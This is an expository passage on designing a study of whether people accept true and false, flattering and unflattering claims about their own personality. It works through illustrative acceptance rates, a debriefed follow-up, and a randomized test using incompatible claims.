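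The result to look for is the difference between how often people accept true claims and how often they accept false ones. Suppose participants accepted 90% of the true flattering claims and 75% of the false ones, but 60% of the true unflattering claims and 20% of the false ones. With equal numbers of true and false claims, the shares of accepted claims that were true would be:

flattering claims: 90 / (90 + 75) ≈ 55%

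unflattering claims: 60 / (60 + 20) = 75%

In that case, a designer should give more weight to a user's agreement with an unwelcome claim than to agreement with a compliment. The designer should also be careful with rejections, because participants would have rejected 40% of the unflattering claims that were true.

A month later, the researchers would repeat the questionnaire without mentioning the accounts. If people who had read a false claim moved towards it more than people who had not, the claim would have changed how they described themselves. The researchers should then tell everybody which accounts were false and check that nobody still believes them.

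This test leaves out the claims that are hardest to judge. A claim such as "You value security more than you admit" contradicts what the user says, so the questionnaire can't confirm it, and friends may disagree. Researchers could still learn something by randomly telling half of the participants that they value security more than they admit and the other half that they value it less than they claim, since the two statements can't both be true of the same person.

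Suppose two groups of 100 people are randomly assigned incompatible claims about their own values, and 70 people in each group agree with the claim they receive. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average, so if the first claim is true of 60% of people, the second can be true of at most 40%. Whatever the real percentages are, at most about 100 people across both groups can be right to agree. Since 140 agreed, at least about 40 of them accepted a false claim about their own values. If only 50 people in each group agreed, the result would be harder to interpret, because all of them might be right or they might have answered at random.
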